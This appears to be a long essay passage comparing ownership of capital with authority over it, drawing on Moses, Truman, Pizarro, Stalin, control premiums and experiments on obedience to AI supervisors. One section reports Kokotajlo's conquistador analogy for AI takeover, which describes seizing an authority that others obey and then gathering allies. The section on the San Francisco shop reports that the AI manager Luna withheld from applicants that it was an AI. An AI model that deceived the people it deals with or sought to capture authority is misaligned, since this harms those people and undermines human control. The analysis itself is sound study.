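They could still block individual projects. In 1939 the War Department refused to allow a bridge that Moses wanted between Brooklyn and Manhattan, and the city got a tunnel instead. New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, brought about his downfall. Moses had often got his way by threatening to resign, but when he tried this in 1962, Rockefeller accepted his resignation from his state posts. Rockefeller then arranged to merge Triborough into a new transport authority. Chase Manhattan Bank, the trustee for the bondholders, sued to protect their contract. The bank's president was the governor's brother David, and the two sides settled. According to Caro, Moses had supported the merger because he expected an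 important role. In March 1968 he instead became a consultant with no authority.

Moses's case is a principal-agent problem in which ignorance played little part. His superiors knew what he was doing but had no easy way to stop him, whereas Kerviel's superiors could have stopped him quickly if they had known they needed to. Moses had given the bondholders a legal claim that happened to protect his own position, and that protection ended when their trustee agreed to a settlement.

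It is less certain how much of the $27 billion Moses steered to his own ends. In *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), the historian Kenneth Jackson and others point out that cities without a Moses also built expressways and cleared slums, often with the same federal money. If another official would have built most of the same things, Moses had enormous leverage but less discretion than Caro's book suggests. He still chose routes and sites, and he could take the land by compulsory purchase. A private developer with the same money would have had to persuade each owner to sell.

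### Presidents who had to persuade

An American president directs far more than Moses did. In fiscal year 1952, the federal government spent about $68 billion, while President Harry Truman's salary was $100,000. Truman also commanded the armed forces. Yet the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president gets little done by giving orders. Truman used to predict that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit at his desk saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen.

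Neustadt's explanation is that the people a president needs have powers and interests of their own. Members of Congress answer to their voters. A cabinet secretary has a department to run, laws to apply and committees of Congress to please. A president can offer these people things they want or make trouble for them, but he usually has to bargain. Neustadt thought a president's success depends on his reputation in Washington for using his advantages skilfully and on his standing with the public.

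Some orders work without bargaining. Neustadt examined three: Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, his seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and Eisenhower's dispatch of troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 to enforce the desegregation of a school. He found that they shared five conditions. It was clear that the president himself had spoken, it was clear what he wanted done, the order was public, its recipients had everything they needed to carry it out, and they did not doubt his right to give it. Only the last condition concerns legitimacy, and the other four can fail even when everyone accepts the president's right to command.

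He also regarded such orders as a damaging last resort. Truman dismissed MacArthur only after the general repeatedly criticised government policy in public, despite instructions to clear his statements with Washington. Eisenhower sent troops only after failing to persuade the governor of Arkansas to co-operate.

The steel seizure shows how an order can succeed at first and fail later. To prevent a strike during the Korean War, Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. Sawyer did so, and the companies' managers kept running them. Truman then wanted him to raise the workers' wages quickly, which would have pressed the companies to settle. According to Neustadt, Sawyer disliked the whole affair and took his time. Before he acted, the Supreme Court forbade any wage change while it considered the case. On 2 June it ruled six to three that the president had no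 right to seize the mills, and a 53-day strike began.

The court's ruling removed the legal basis of Truman's authority over the mills, and the government gave them back at once. This fits Weber's account of legal authority. Sawyer's delay does not, because he did not deny that Truman was entitled to direct him. Truman was in the position of an owner with a reluctant manager. Sawyer had different preferences, and he knew that a president could not easily oversee the details or dismiss him in the middle of a crisis.

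The two accounts are therefore less neatly divided than they seemed. Weak oversight can reduce a holder's power as well as create it, since his subordinates are also agents, and he may oversee them weakly. Weber recognised this when he compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. He thought that officials guarded their knowledge because it gave them power.

Later political scientists have argued that Neustadt underrated orders. William Howell, in *Power without Persuasion* (2003), showed that presidents often change policy on their own and that Congress and the courts seldom reverse them. Truman's July 1948 order on equal treatment in the armed forces supports both views. He issued it without Congress, which would not have passed it as a law, and nobody overturned it. But the army kept most of its units segregated until the Korean War left it short of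 soldiers.

### Pizarro and the captive emperor

Francisco Pizarro had no standing with the people whose labour he came to direct. The Spanish crown had named him governor of Peru, but the title meant nothing to the Incas. He reached their empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, who served for a share of the plunder rather than wages. He and his partners had supplied the ships and much of the equipment. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huascar and was camped near the town of Cajamarca with tens of thousands of troops.

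On 16 November, Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square, attacked his attendants and took him prisoner. The emperor's army did not counter-attack. For the next eight months Atahualpa gave orders from captivity, and much of the empire carried them out. He promised a ransom, and his subjects brought about six tonnes of gold and twelve of silver, based on the totals recorded by Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez. He also guaranteed the safety of the Spaniards who went to collect it. Three of them travelled to the capital, Cuzco, which one of his armies held, and stripped gold from its main temple.

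Pizarro could not have bought these services, because the Inca state used no money and ran mostly on labour that its subjects owed to their rulers. A foreigner with tonnes of gold could have hired few people. Pizarro also could not have forced millions of people to obey with 168 men, but he needed to coerce only one man, whose orders the rest already followed. Their obedience is a clear case of traditional authority in Weber's sense, since Inca emperors claimed descent from the sun.

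Atahualpa was still an agent with aims of his own. While collecting the ransom, he had Huascar killed, which removed the rival whom Pizarro might have put in his place. His subjects obeyed him, not Pizarro, and the Spaniards were never sure what else he was ordering. They executed him in July 1533, fearing that an army was on its way to rescue him.

Pizarro then ruled through other members of the royal family, chiefly Manco Inca, a half-brother of both Atahualpa and Huascar. In 1536 Manco escaped and besieged Cuzco with a vast army. He was now using his standing against the Spaniards. On Weber's account alone, their rule should have collapsed. It survived because reinforcements had arrived and thousands of Andeans, including members of the royal family, fought on their side. Nobody in Peru could dismiss Pizarro, and the king was months away by sea. A group of Spaniards who felt cheated of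 their share of the conquest killed Pizarro in 1541.

### The conquests as a precedent for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers Pizarro together with Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' wealth and troops, knew little about the places they attacked, and quarrelled with their own side. Their weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo attributes much of their success to strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI system might take over without miraculous technology or more resources than everyone else combined. He imagines a war in which one human side's AI advisers become the real rulers, and the humans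 who obey them suppress those who don't.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and invited corrections. Some commenters replied that European diseases had defeated the American empires. He answered that disease could not explain Afonso's victories, and that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had first fled the city, and it also struck Cortés's local allies. He accepted that epidemics might have caused disorder that the Spaniards exploited. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

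Many historians believe that smallpox killed Atahualpa's father and so led to the Inca civil war. Robert McCaa and two colleagues questioned this in *Why Blame Smallpox?* (2004), because the early descriptions of his illness are second-hand, inconsistent and written well after the event. The civil war matters to Kokotajlo's argument whatever caused it. Atahualpa had enemies all over the empire when Pizarro arrived, and many of them at first welcomed the Spaniards who captured him.

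Local allies are a more serious difficulty. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that the familiar story of a handful of Spaniards defeating an empire leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. But many of those warriors came from cities that had their own reasons for wanting to destroy the Aztecs, and they might have gone home if Cortés had ordered them to do something else. They were partners whose aims matched his for a while, much as the division manager may get her way only because her superior wants the same thing.

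Kokotajlo also thought that the conquistadors had few failures. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, led one. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and tried the same method, seizing one chief after another. But each chief had authority only in his own territory, so de Soto had to start again whenever he moved on. He died in 1542 without having conquered anything, and only about half of his men came back. His failure suggests that Pizarro succeeded in large part because people across thousands of kilometres obeyed a single Inca ruler.

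For AI, the conquests support the conclusion that a small force can gain a great deal by capturing an authority that others already obey, especially in a divided country. The force then has to find allies before that authority stops being useful to it. This conclusion is narrower than a general rule that small forces can defeat large ones.

### What neither account explains

The principal-agent account explains Kerviel better than Weber's does, because one telephone call to a supposed trading partner would have ended his power at any time. It also explains Moses better, provided that weak oversight includes owners who can see what an agent is doing but would lose too much by stopping him. Weber's account explains Pizarro better, since the Incas delivered the ransom because they still regarded his prisoner as their ruler. Both accounts are needed for the presidents. Weber's explains the soldiers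 at Little Rock and the return of the steel mills, and the principal-agent account explains Sawyer's delay.

Neither account explains how these men came to be in a position to give orders. One covers why people obey an office and the other why owners supervise it badly, but both assume the office already exists. Pizarro relied on an ambush that could easily have failed. Moses wrote much of the law that defined his own powers, whereas in the usual principal-agent model the principal offers the contract.

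Kerviel's trades raise a further problem for Weber, whose theory is about people who accept a duty to obey. Kerviel's orders were passed on by computers, which checked his login and the size of each order and carried out whatever met those conditions. When machines do the work of subordinates, nearly all orders can be carried out even if nobody believes that the person giving them is entitled to do so.

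## What owners can do that office-holders cannot

Kerviel, Moses and Truman each directed far more than he owned and lost that power when someone else withdrew it. A rich man can also lose his fortune, but usually through his own bad decisions, whereas an office-holder can lose his power because a superior changes his mind. This is one reason to prefer a fairly small sum of one's own to control of a large budget.

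The table compares a man who owns $10 million with the division manager, who directs $100 million a year.

| | Owner of $10 million | Manager with a $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Can sell it, give it away or leave it to his children | Her superiors choose her successor |
| Saving | Keeps what he doesn't spend, and earns a return on it | Usually loses what she hasn't spent by the end of the year |
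| Secrecy | Can keep most of his purposes to himself | Leaves records that superiors and auditors can read |
| Reasons | Owes nobody an explanation | Has to justify large decisions |
| Permitted uses | Anything lawful | The company's business |
| Dismissal | Keeps the money if he loses his job | Loses the whole budget at once |
| Protection in court | Can sue anyone who takes it | Can sue for pay or compensation, but seldom gets the post back |

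Being able to save gives owners a larger advantage than it may seem. A manager who can steer 1 per cent of a $100 million budget has $1 million a year for her own ends, but she can't save five years of it for a $5 million project. An owner with $10 million can wait ten years for a good opportunity and, at a return of 4 per cent above inflation, would then have $14.8 million to spend on it.

Having to give reasons also limits what she can do. If she can't admit a purpose to her superiors, she has to disguise it as one she can admit, and many purposes can't be disguised as the business of a manufacturing company.

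Some forms of control over companies are closer to ownership in these respects than others. According to Means, people who control a company through its shares can often sell that control or leave it to their heirs, and the public often doesn't know who they are. The trustees of a voting trust cannot sell their position, and they have openly accepted its duties. He suspected that this was why large companies seldom used voting trusts.

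### A purpose that takes twenty years

Suppose the owner and the manager both want to pay for research into a rare disease for the next twenty years. A researcher costs $150,000 a year. If the owner invests his $10 million at 2 per cent above inflation, he can spend about $610,000 a year before the money runs out at the end of the twenty years. That pays for four researchers, or about 80 years of one researcher's work.

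The manager can direct $1 million a year, so at first she can hire more researchers than the owner, whose entire fortune is a tenth of her annual budget. But she can expect to keep her post for only three years, and her successor will have no reason to continue a medical project in a manufacturing company. Even if all her staff co-operate, she can pay for only about 20 years of one researcher's work in that time. She would have to stay for twelve years, without anybody objecting, to match what the owner can fund.

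### Powers that are not for sale

Some actions require a public office, however much money a person has. A planning officer can grant a building permit, and a police chief can send officers to make an arrest. A foreign minister can commit her country to a treaty, while a billionaire who signed the same treaty would not bind anyone. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, other states may assume that a foreign minister represents her country without asking her for proof.

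These powers cannot be bought or sold because the law forbids it, and laws can change. Until 1871, a rich man could buy a commission in the British infantry or cavalry and sell it when he retired.

Officials also sell public powers illegally, but someone who buys a permit with a bribe cannot ask a judge to enforce the bargain. *"Battle of the Century" in Whiting* (Banik, 2020) recounts that the American interior secretary, Albert Fall, secretly took bribes in 1922 from two oilmen, Harry Sinclair and Edward Doheny, in return for exclusive rights to drill in the navy's oil reserves. Doheny, who had sent Fall $100,000 in cash, told a Senate committee that he expected to make about $100 million from his lease. Fall could sell so cheaply because the oil belonged to the public. The courts cancelled the leases, and Fall became the first member of an American cabinet to go to prison for crimes in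 office.

Public office is therefore the best support for the strong form of the claim, that authority over capital is worth more than owning the same amount. But not every official is powerful, because the law leaves many of them, such as the clerk who sends out pensions, almost no discretion. Rich people can also buy substitutes for many public powers. They can buy land that already has a building permit, hire private guards, or pay lawyers and lobbyists to influence officials' decisions.

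### What comes with a post

Almost everything in a company can be bought at some price, but a manager can use an organisation that already exists. Suppose she runs a division that makes water pumps and is about to develop a new one, which will take 200 engineers and cost $30 million. A diesel model and an electric one look equally profitable to her superiors. She wants the electric one because she cares about air pollution, so she recommends it, and they approve it at no cost to her.

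The man with $10 million can't afford to develop the pump himself. Even with $30 million, he would have to find 200 engineers, teach them to work together, and find factories to build the pump and dealers to sell it. The manager's engineers already know the division's older designs and the mistakes in them.

He could instead offer the company money to choose the electric pump. Even $500,000 might be enough, since the company expects to lose nothing by choosing it. But he would have to hear about the decision before she made it, and directors who received such an offer from a stranger might suspect that the pump was worth much more to him than he was offering and raise the price. Her advantage comes largely from knowing about the decision and being there when the company makes it.

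A man who owned $100 million could probably develop the pump himself, although more slowly, so the example doesn't establish the strong form of the claim. The example also depends on the manager wanting something that the company might have done anyway. Her engineers and factories would be useless for research into a rare disease.

### Turning money into authority

An owner who lacks authority can buy some, most simply by paying wages. With $10 million, he could employ 100 people for a year at $100,000 each and give them orders within the limits of their contracts. His authority over them would end after that year, when the money ran out.

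An owner with $10 million usually gets better value by buying a controlling stake. If 20 per cent of the shares are enough, that money could give him control of a company worth $50 million, with its staff, machines and customers. He would still own the shares and could sell them later. He could also borrow against the company's assets to buy all of it, though the lenders would then want a say in how he ran it.

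The law can make buying control of a company more expensive. Kandel and colleagues describe a 1968 London Stock Exchange rule that requires anybody who bids for 30 per cent or more of a company's shares to bid for all of them. To go from 29 to 30 per cent of a $50 million company, a shareholder would have to be ready to buy the other 71 per cent, which would cost more than $35 million.

Almost no private fortune is large enough to buy a majority of a very large company. Means thought it practically impossible for an outsider to do so at General Motors, and wrote that even a Rockefeller would think twice before trying it at Standard Oil of Indiana.

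### Turning authority into money

The lawful way to turn authority into money is to earn a salary and save part of it. If the division manager saved $150,000 a year, she would have $1.5 million after ten years, before investment returns. Favours can bring in more. An official who awards a contract may later get a well-paid job with the contractor, even if neither promised the other anything.

Office-holders can also divert money. According to Banik, four oil executives set up a shell company in 1921, the Continental Trading Company, which bought millions of barrels of oil at $1.50 each and resold them to the executives' own companies at $1.75. Every million barrels moved $250,000 from those companies to the four men. One of them was Colonel Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. He denied involvement under oath but eventually acknowledged holding some of the bonds that Continental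 had used to distribute its profits.

A secret company that charges an obvious mark-up is easy to condemn once somebody finds it. In *Private Benefits of Control*, Dyck and Zingales (2002) think that milder versions are more common. Experts can honestly disagree about the fair price of a product, so nobody could prove in court that a company had paid 2 per cent too much. If the company bought $500 million of supplies a year from a firm that its controlling shareholder owned, overpaying by 2 per cent would bring that firm an extra $10 million. The shareholder could also hear of a promising investment through his position and make it through another company he owned. Dyck and Zingales point out that this isn't always wasteful, since the first company may not want the investment and might get very little for the information.

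People who divert money in ways that nobody can prove leave little for researchers to measure, so Dyck and Zingales looked at what buyers pay for control. When someone sells a controlling block of shares, the buyer often pays more per share than the market price. Ordinary shareholders get the same dividends per share as he does, so the extra money should reflect benefits that only the person in control receives. Dyck and Zingales compared the price of the block with the market price after the announcement, when investors knew who the new controller would be:

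value of control = (block price − market price) ÷ market price × fraction of shares in the block

In January 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers bought 53 per cent of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share, 40 per cent more than the market price of 363 shekels after the announcement. Because they paid this premium on 53 per cent of the shares, control was worth about 21 per cent of the value of all the company's shares.

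In 412 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000, control was worth on average 14 per cent of the value of a company's shares if each country counts equally, and 10 per cent if each sale does. Country averages ranged from −4 per cent in Japan to 65 per cent in Brazil. In the United States the figure was 1.8 per cent, or 3.5 per cent after correcting for buyers expected to run the company better than the sellers had. The value can be negative because a controlling shareholder has much of his wealth tied up in one company, and people may blame him if it fails. In most of the Japanese cases, a company in financial trouble had issued new shares to the buyer.

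The averages for single countries are uncertain because some are based on as few as two sales. Dyck and Zingales note that the economist Tatiana Nenova estimated the value of control in Brazil at 23 per cent by comparing the prices of shares with different voting rights. Dyck and Zingales's published version (2004) used 393 sales and reported the same average and range. The value of control may have fallen since. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found a significant decline in data from 1999 to 2007.

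Control was worth less in countries that had and enforced laws protecting small shareholders. Dyck and Zingales found that newspaper circulation and tax compliance mattered at least as much. Readers can shame a controlling shareholder, and tax inspectors, like small shareholders, want to know a company's true income.

These estimates count against the strong form as applied to companies. At the average of 14 per cent, control of a company whose shares are worth $1 billion brings private benefits of $140 million, while somebody who owned all the shares would have $1 billion. The division manager would presumably get a smaller percentage than a controlling shareholder, because her superiors can dismiss her. But the estimates leave out people who want control for the sake of an ideal and can't afford to outbid a businessman. They also leave out public powers, which can't legally be sold.

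### Votes that managers collect

Owners can reinvest their profits and become richer. Office-holders can do something similar if they influence who chooses the next office-holders.

Means explained how managers keep control of a company with many small shareholders. A shareholder can ignore the annual election, travel to the meeting to cast a few votes that will make no difference, or sign a proxy, a form that hands his votes to a committee. The managers choose that committee, and it elects the directors, who keep the managers in their posts. Means found only one close parallel, the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

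Shareholders can break this circle if they are angry enough. They threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whose critics accused them of trying to turn customers into vegetarians. But a rebellion is expensive, as Rockefeller found when he fought to remove Colonel Stewart over the Continental affair. He asked for Stewart's resignation in April 1928, in a letter quoted in Time's *Rockefeller v. Stewart*, and the shareholders did not vote Stewart out until almost a year later.

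John D. Rockefeller Jr. had to canvass some 58,000 Standard Oil of Indiana shareholders, and he hired Charles Evans Hughes, a former secretary of state, to lead his lawyers. Stewart could use the company's resources. His board declared a 50 per cent stock dividend during the fight, which Time took as a reminder of what the board could do for shareholders, and he sought the votes of 16,000 employees who owned shares.

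Means adds that those in control of a company can charge it for defending their position. If each side had spent $300,000, Stewart would have paid almost nothing, while Rockefeller would have paid his own $300,000 and, through his shares, 14.5 per cent of Stewart's expenses, a total of $343,500.

Rockefeller won because votes were counted by share, not by shareholder. Banik reports that about twice as many shareholders backed Stewart as him. Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have kept control with a 15 per cent holding.

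### Stalin's appointments

Joseph Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922, a post that did not look powerful. Boris Souvarine, a French Communist who later wrote Stalin's biography, recalled that earlier party secretaries had filed documents, sent out circulars and carried out the leadership's decisions without encroaching on its authority. Yet that December Lenin wrote in his *Letter to the Congress* (1922) that Stalin had concentrated unlimited authority in his hands and might not always use it cautiously. In an addition to the letter, Lenin proposed replacing Stalin with somebody more patient and polite.

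*Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) describes the usual explanation of Stalin's rise, a "circular flow of power". Stalin appointed local party secretaries and kept them in their jobs, and they voted for him at party congresses, which let him remove his rivals and appoint more secretaries. He needed neither wealth nor fame for this. According to *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, Nikita Khrushchev told the 1956 party congress that 99 per cent of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. In May 1924, after Lenin's death, the Central Committee heard Lenin's letter, but Stalin and his allies Zinoviev and Kamenev got the party congress to suppress it.

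Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, disputes this explanation. The party grew from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and Stalin's staff could barely keep up. In their own records, they described assigning people "completely blindly", and Harris found very little evidence in the archives that Stalin chose them for their loyalty to him. In his view, local secretaries had their own reasons to side with Stalin and the rest of the leadership. In 1923 Leon Trotsky demanded that party members elect all their committees and that the leadership stop appointing local officials. The secretaries were struggling with famine, unemployment and feuds among their colleagues, and thought elections would make all this worse.

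Harris's evidence weakens the idea that Stalin had a personal following, but appointments still matter on his account, because Stalin could benefit from the system without having selected each person in it. Elections would also have put many secretaries' jobs at risk, so even a secretary whom Stalin's staff had picked blindly had something to lose if Trotsky won.

Stewart could not protect himself as well as Stalin could, because the shareholders who removed him had bought or inherited their votes and he could not take those votes away. A local secretary's influence at a Soviet party congress came with his post, and Stalin's office could move him to a different one.

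## Whether people follow an AI system that is put in charge

A company giving the division manager's job to an AI system could transfer her budget in an afternoon by changing who may approve payments, but that would not make her staff obey the system. The capital equivalent is proportional to compliance. If her staff carried out 90 per cent of her orders but only 45 per cent of the system's, the system could bring about half as much as she could with the same budget.

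Weber's theory allows for people either to follow an AI system that is put in charge or to refuse. Staff under legal authority obey the rules and whoever holds an office under those rules, so it may not matter whether the office-holder is human. But staff must also believe the rules are valid, and they may not accept a rule that puts a machine over them.

### A pointless rule

In December 2025, Suri, Gächter and Kube tested whether people obey a rule less readily when it comes from a machine (*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, 2026). Each of the 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. Pressing it at once earned $2. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds, so anyone who obeyed gave up at least $1.20.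 There was no penalty for breaking the rule, and obeying it helped nobody.

The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the other 490 that it came from another user of Prolific, the website used to recruit them. In the ChatGPT group 64.3 per cent obeyed, compared with 63.9 per cent in the other group. The researchers had predicted that people would obey the human's rule more. With groups of this size, the true difference could be up to about six percentage points in either direction.

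Participants did notice who had set the rule. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to other Prolific users at 5.7 on average and to ChatGPT at 3.9. The ChatGPT group was also much less inclined to agree that the rule felt as if it came from a real person. But they obeyed it just as often and had similar beliefs about how many others would obey it and how many would disapprove of breaking it. Closeness still seemed to matter within each group, since people who felt closer to the rule-setter were more willing to obey when they thought others did.

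Suri and colleagues reasoned that only respect for rules or a wish to meet other people's expectations could explain obedience, because obeying cost money and did no good. Obeying for these reasons is close to what Weber meant by obeying an order because it is an order. The experiment is unusually well controlled, since the two groups differed only in who they thought had chosen the rule.

But ChatGPT did very little in this experiment. The researchers wrote the rule themselves and asked ChatGPT in 100 separate conversations whether it would adopt the rule. It said yes in 45 of them. In an earlier survey, 28 per cent of 291 Prolific users had said yes to the same question. The researchers then presented the rule to both groups of participants in the experiment's instructions, so participants may have obeyed it because it was part of the experiment. In earlier experiments of this kind, where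 the rule came from the experimenter, 51 to 65 per cent of people obeyed.

Obeying also cost participants less than it appears. Each participant's bonus depended on one task picked at random from four, including the coin game. If each task was equally likely to be picked, obeying cost about 30 cents on average. People who give up that much to follow a chatbot's rule might not make a larger sacrifice, such as giving up a weekend.

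### An order to harm someone

The management researchers Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott ran four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, on how people respond to orders that most would consider wrong. Participants followed these orders less closely when an AI supervisor gave them than when a human supervisor did.

In the first experiment, each participant played a personnel officer at a company short of money and had to propose a pay cut of up to $5,000 for an employee called Jamie Williams. Williams was 28, earned $38,500 a year and was raising a two-year-old alone. After the participant proposed a figure, a supervisor ordered a cut of $4,151, nearly 11 per cent of the salary, on the grounds that single parents were likely to miss more work. The participant then gave a final figure. For some participants the supervisor was Alex Davie, a senior personnel specialist, and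 for others it was CompNet, a computer program. In the story, either supervisor would judge the participant's performance and decide on promotions and raises.

After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 491 participants. They analysed participants' written reasons for their decisions and concluded that perceived mind helped to explain the difference. People perceive more mind in a supervisor when they think it is more able to feel emotions and plan ahead. Two further experiments varied how much mind the supervisor appeared to have, the first using two AI supervisors and the second using two human ones. The last experiment put real money at stake, and people again resisted the AI supervisor more.

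Jamie Williams was fictional, and participants in the first experiment risked no real promotion, so they may have been braver than they would be at work. This applies to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them unless people find it especially easy to imagine defying a program. The experiment with real money makes that explanation less likely.

### A robot and a dull task

A 2013 study by Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba found a large gap between obedience to a person and obedience to a robot, although the orders hurt nobody. The researchers asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew into the thousands. Participants could leave whenever they liked and keep their pay. A man in a lab coat supervised 14 of them, and a humanoid robot a little over half a metre tall, secretly controlled by an operator, supervised the other 13.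 When participants tried to stop, the supervisor urged them to go on.

Twelve of the 14 people with the man (86 per cent) were still renaming files when the researchers ended the session after 80 minutes, compared with six of the 13 people with the robot (46 per cent). Such small groups make the size of the gap very uncertain. If two more people had quit with the man and two fewer with the robot, the figures would have been 71 and 62 per cent. Even so, six people spent 80 minutes on useless work because a toy-sized robot told them to, though it could do nothing to them if they left.

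### Why the results differ

The three sets of orders differed in several ways at once.

| | Coin game | Pay cut (first experiment) | Renaming files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the person who obeyed | $1.20, if the game counted | None in real life | Up to 80 minutes of dull work |
| Harm to anyone else | None | A fictional employee lost pay | None |
| Response to a refusal | None | A worse appraisal, in the story | Urging to continue |
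| Who got more obedience | Neither | The human | The human |

A moral difference between the orders could explain why people treated ChatGPT and a human alike in the coin game but not in the pay-cut experiment. Someone who cuts a single parent's pay may want to share the blame, and sharing it with a human, Alex Davie, is easier than sharing it with an AI system, CompNet. But this does not explain why people obeyed the man much more than the robot when told to rename files, which harms nobody.

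Perceived mind could explain both experiments in which the human did better. It explains the coin game less well, because participants felt more distant from ChatGPT but still obeyed it. Closeness differs from perceived mind, but if mind were generally important, a machine that people regard as distant and unlike a person should lose some authority.

The gap may also depend on whether people have to refuse somebody in person. The man in the lab coat could look disappointed or annoyed, and many people would rather keep renaming files than argue with him. Refusing a robot is much less embarrassing. In the coin game nobody watched either group, so the human did not have this advantage. Similarly, Milgram found that far fewer participants obeyed when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. This explanation is a guess that fits the results, but researchers could test it by telling half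 the players in the coin game that whoever set the rule would see whether they obeyed.

Another possibility is that people object to machines only in certain kinds of work. Suri and colleagues cite an experiment on screening job applicants in which people trusted human colleagues more than AI systems. The pay-cut experiment also concerned a personnel decision. People can be quite trusting in other settings. In another study Suri and colleagues cite, participants could send money to ChatGPT in the hope that it would return some. They sent 54 per cent of what they had, and still sent 41 per cent after learning that it had instructions to act selfishly.

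Human backing cannot be the whole explanation. The two groups in the coin game may have behaved so similarly because researchers presented the rule. But in the Jamie Williams story, the company had made CompNet the participant's supervisor, with power over promotions, and people still resisted it more than they resisted Alex Davie.

Most of the division manager's orders, such as to change a supplier or finish one job before another, hurt nobody, so they are more like the rule about coins than the order about Jamie Williams. If the experiments are a guide, staff might obey an AI system in her post nearly as much as they obey her in routine matters, but less when it ordered something plainly wrong. That would give the owners some protection if the system misused its post, but only when the staff could see the harm. They probably couldn't see it in an order to buy from a favoured supplier.

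None of these experiments lasted longer than an ordinary meeting. Working for an AI system for months is different, because employees learn how it behaves when they disobey.

### A shop in San Francisco

Software has given orders to workers for years. Companies such as Uber use it to direct and penalise drivers, and automated systems have dismissed people, especially temporary workers. Andon Labs, a research company founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund in 2023, wanted to see whether a language model could do the whole job of a manager. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Its manager is Luna, an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop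 and make a profit.

Luna chose the stock of books, candles, games and prints, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. It offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI system unless they asked. Luna left this out of the job advertisements on the grounds that it would probably deter good candidates.

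Humans supplied everything that required legal standing. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a total of $270,000, which is nearly three times Luna's whole budget. It also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as promising that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and adding "For now." A second program checks whether Luna follows its instructions and alerts Andon Labs if it doesn't, so that people there can step in.

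Within these limits, Luna had fairly wide discretion. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's second week, Luna wrote that it had that week ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals to sell local art, and changed employees' shifts, all without human approval. When a checkout tool broke, it asked "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. The same post answers "technically yes" to whether Luna could dismiss staff. An AI system's description of its own powers is weak evidence, and the company's later account of a dismissal is much better evidence of them.

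The staff seem to have found Luna easy to work for, although not all of them liked it. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity" (*The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026). Others described working under an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting" (Ynet, *AI agent put in charge of human workers*). Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* quotes one employee who disliked the arrangement very much but stayed because he needed a job. He obeyed for his wage, which Andon Labs guaranteed.

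Luna's orders also had less force when nobody was there to back them up. An employee working alone once wrote that they were heading out and would be back soon. Luna immediately told them to stop, or to turn around if they had already stepped outside. The camera showed an empty shop with the door open. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, which quotes the exchange, doesn't establish whether the employee ignored the order or saw it too late. A human manager in the shop could have tried to stop the employee at the door, or at least served the customers.

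The shop did, however, depend completely on Luna for sales, because customers buy things by picking up a telephone and talking to it. Two doctors from a Boston hospital visited in June, when Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The doctors then spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken. The employee followed a procedure that made no sense while Luna was offline, much as participants in the coin game waited for a plus sign.

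### How the shop dismissed an employee

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human. Its records show that people did a large part of the dismissal, although the title of Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributes it to the model.

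Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked it whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook because its model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time.

One employee began to arrive late almost every day and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday. Luna excused each late arrival. When the employee said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and that the shop was always quiet at that hour, but the employee didn't clock in until 11:08.

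After some months, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It judged dismissal premature because it had no earlier formal step on file. Luna's first recommendation on the evidence it had would therefore have kept the employee in the job.

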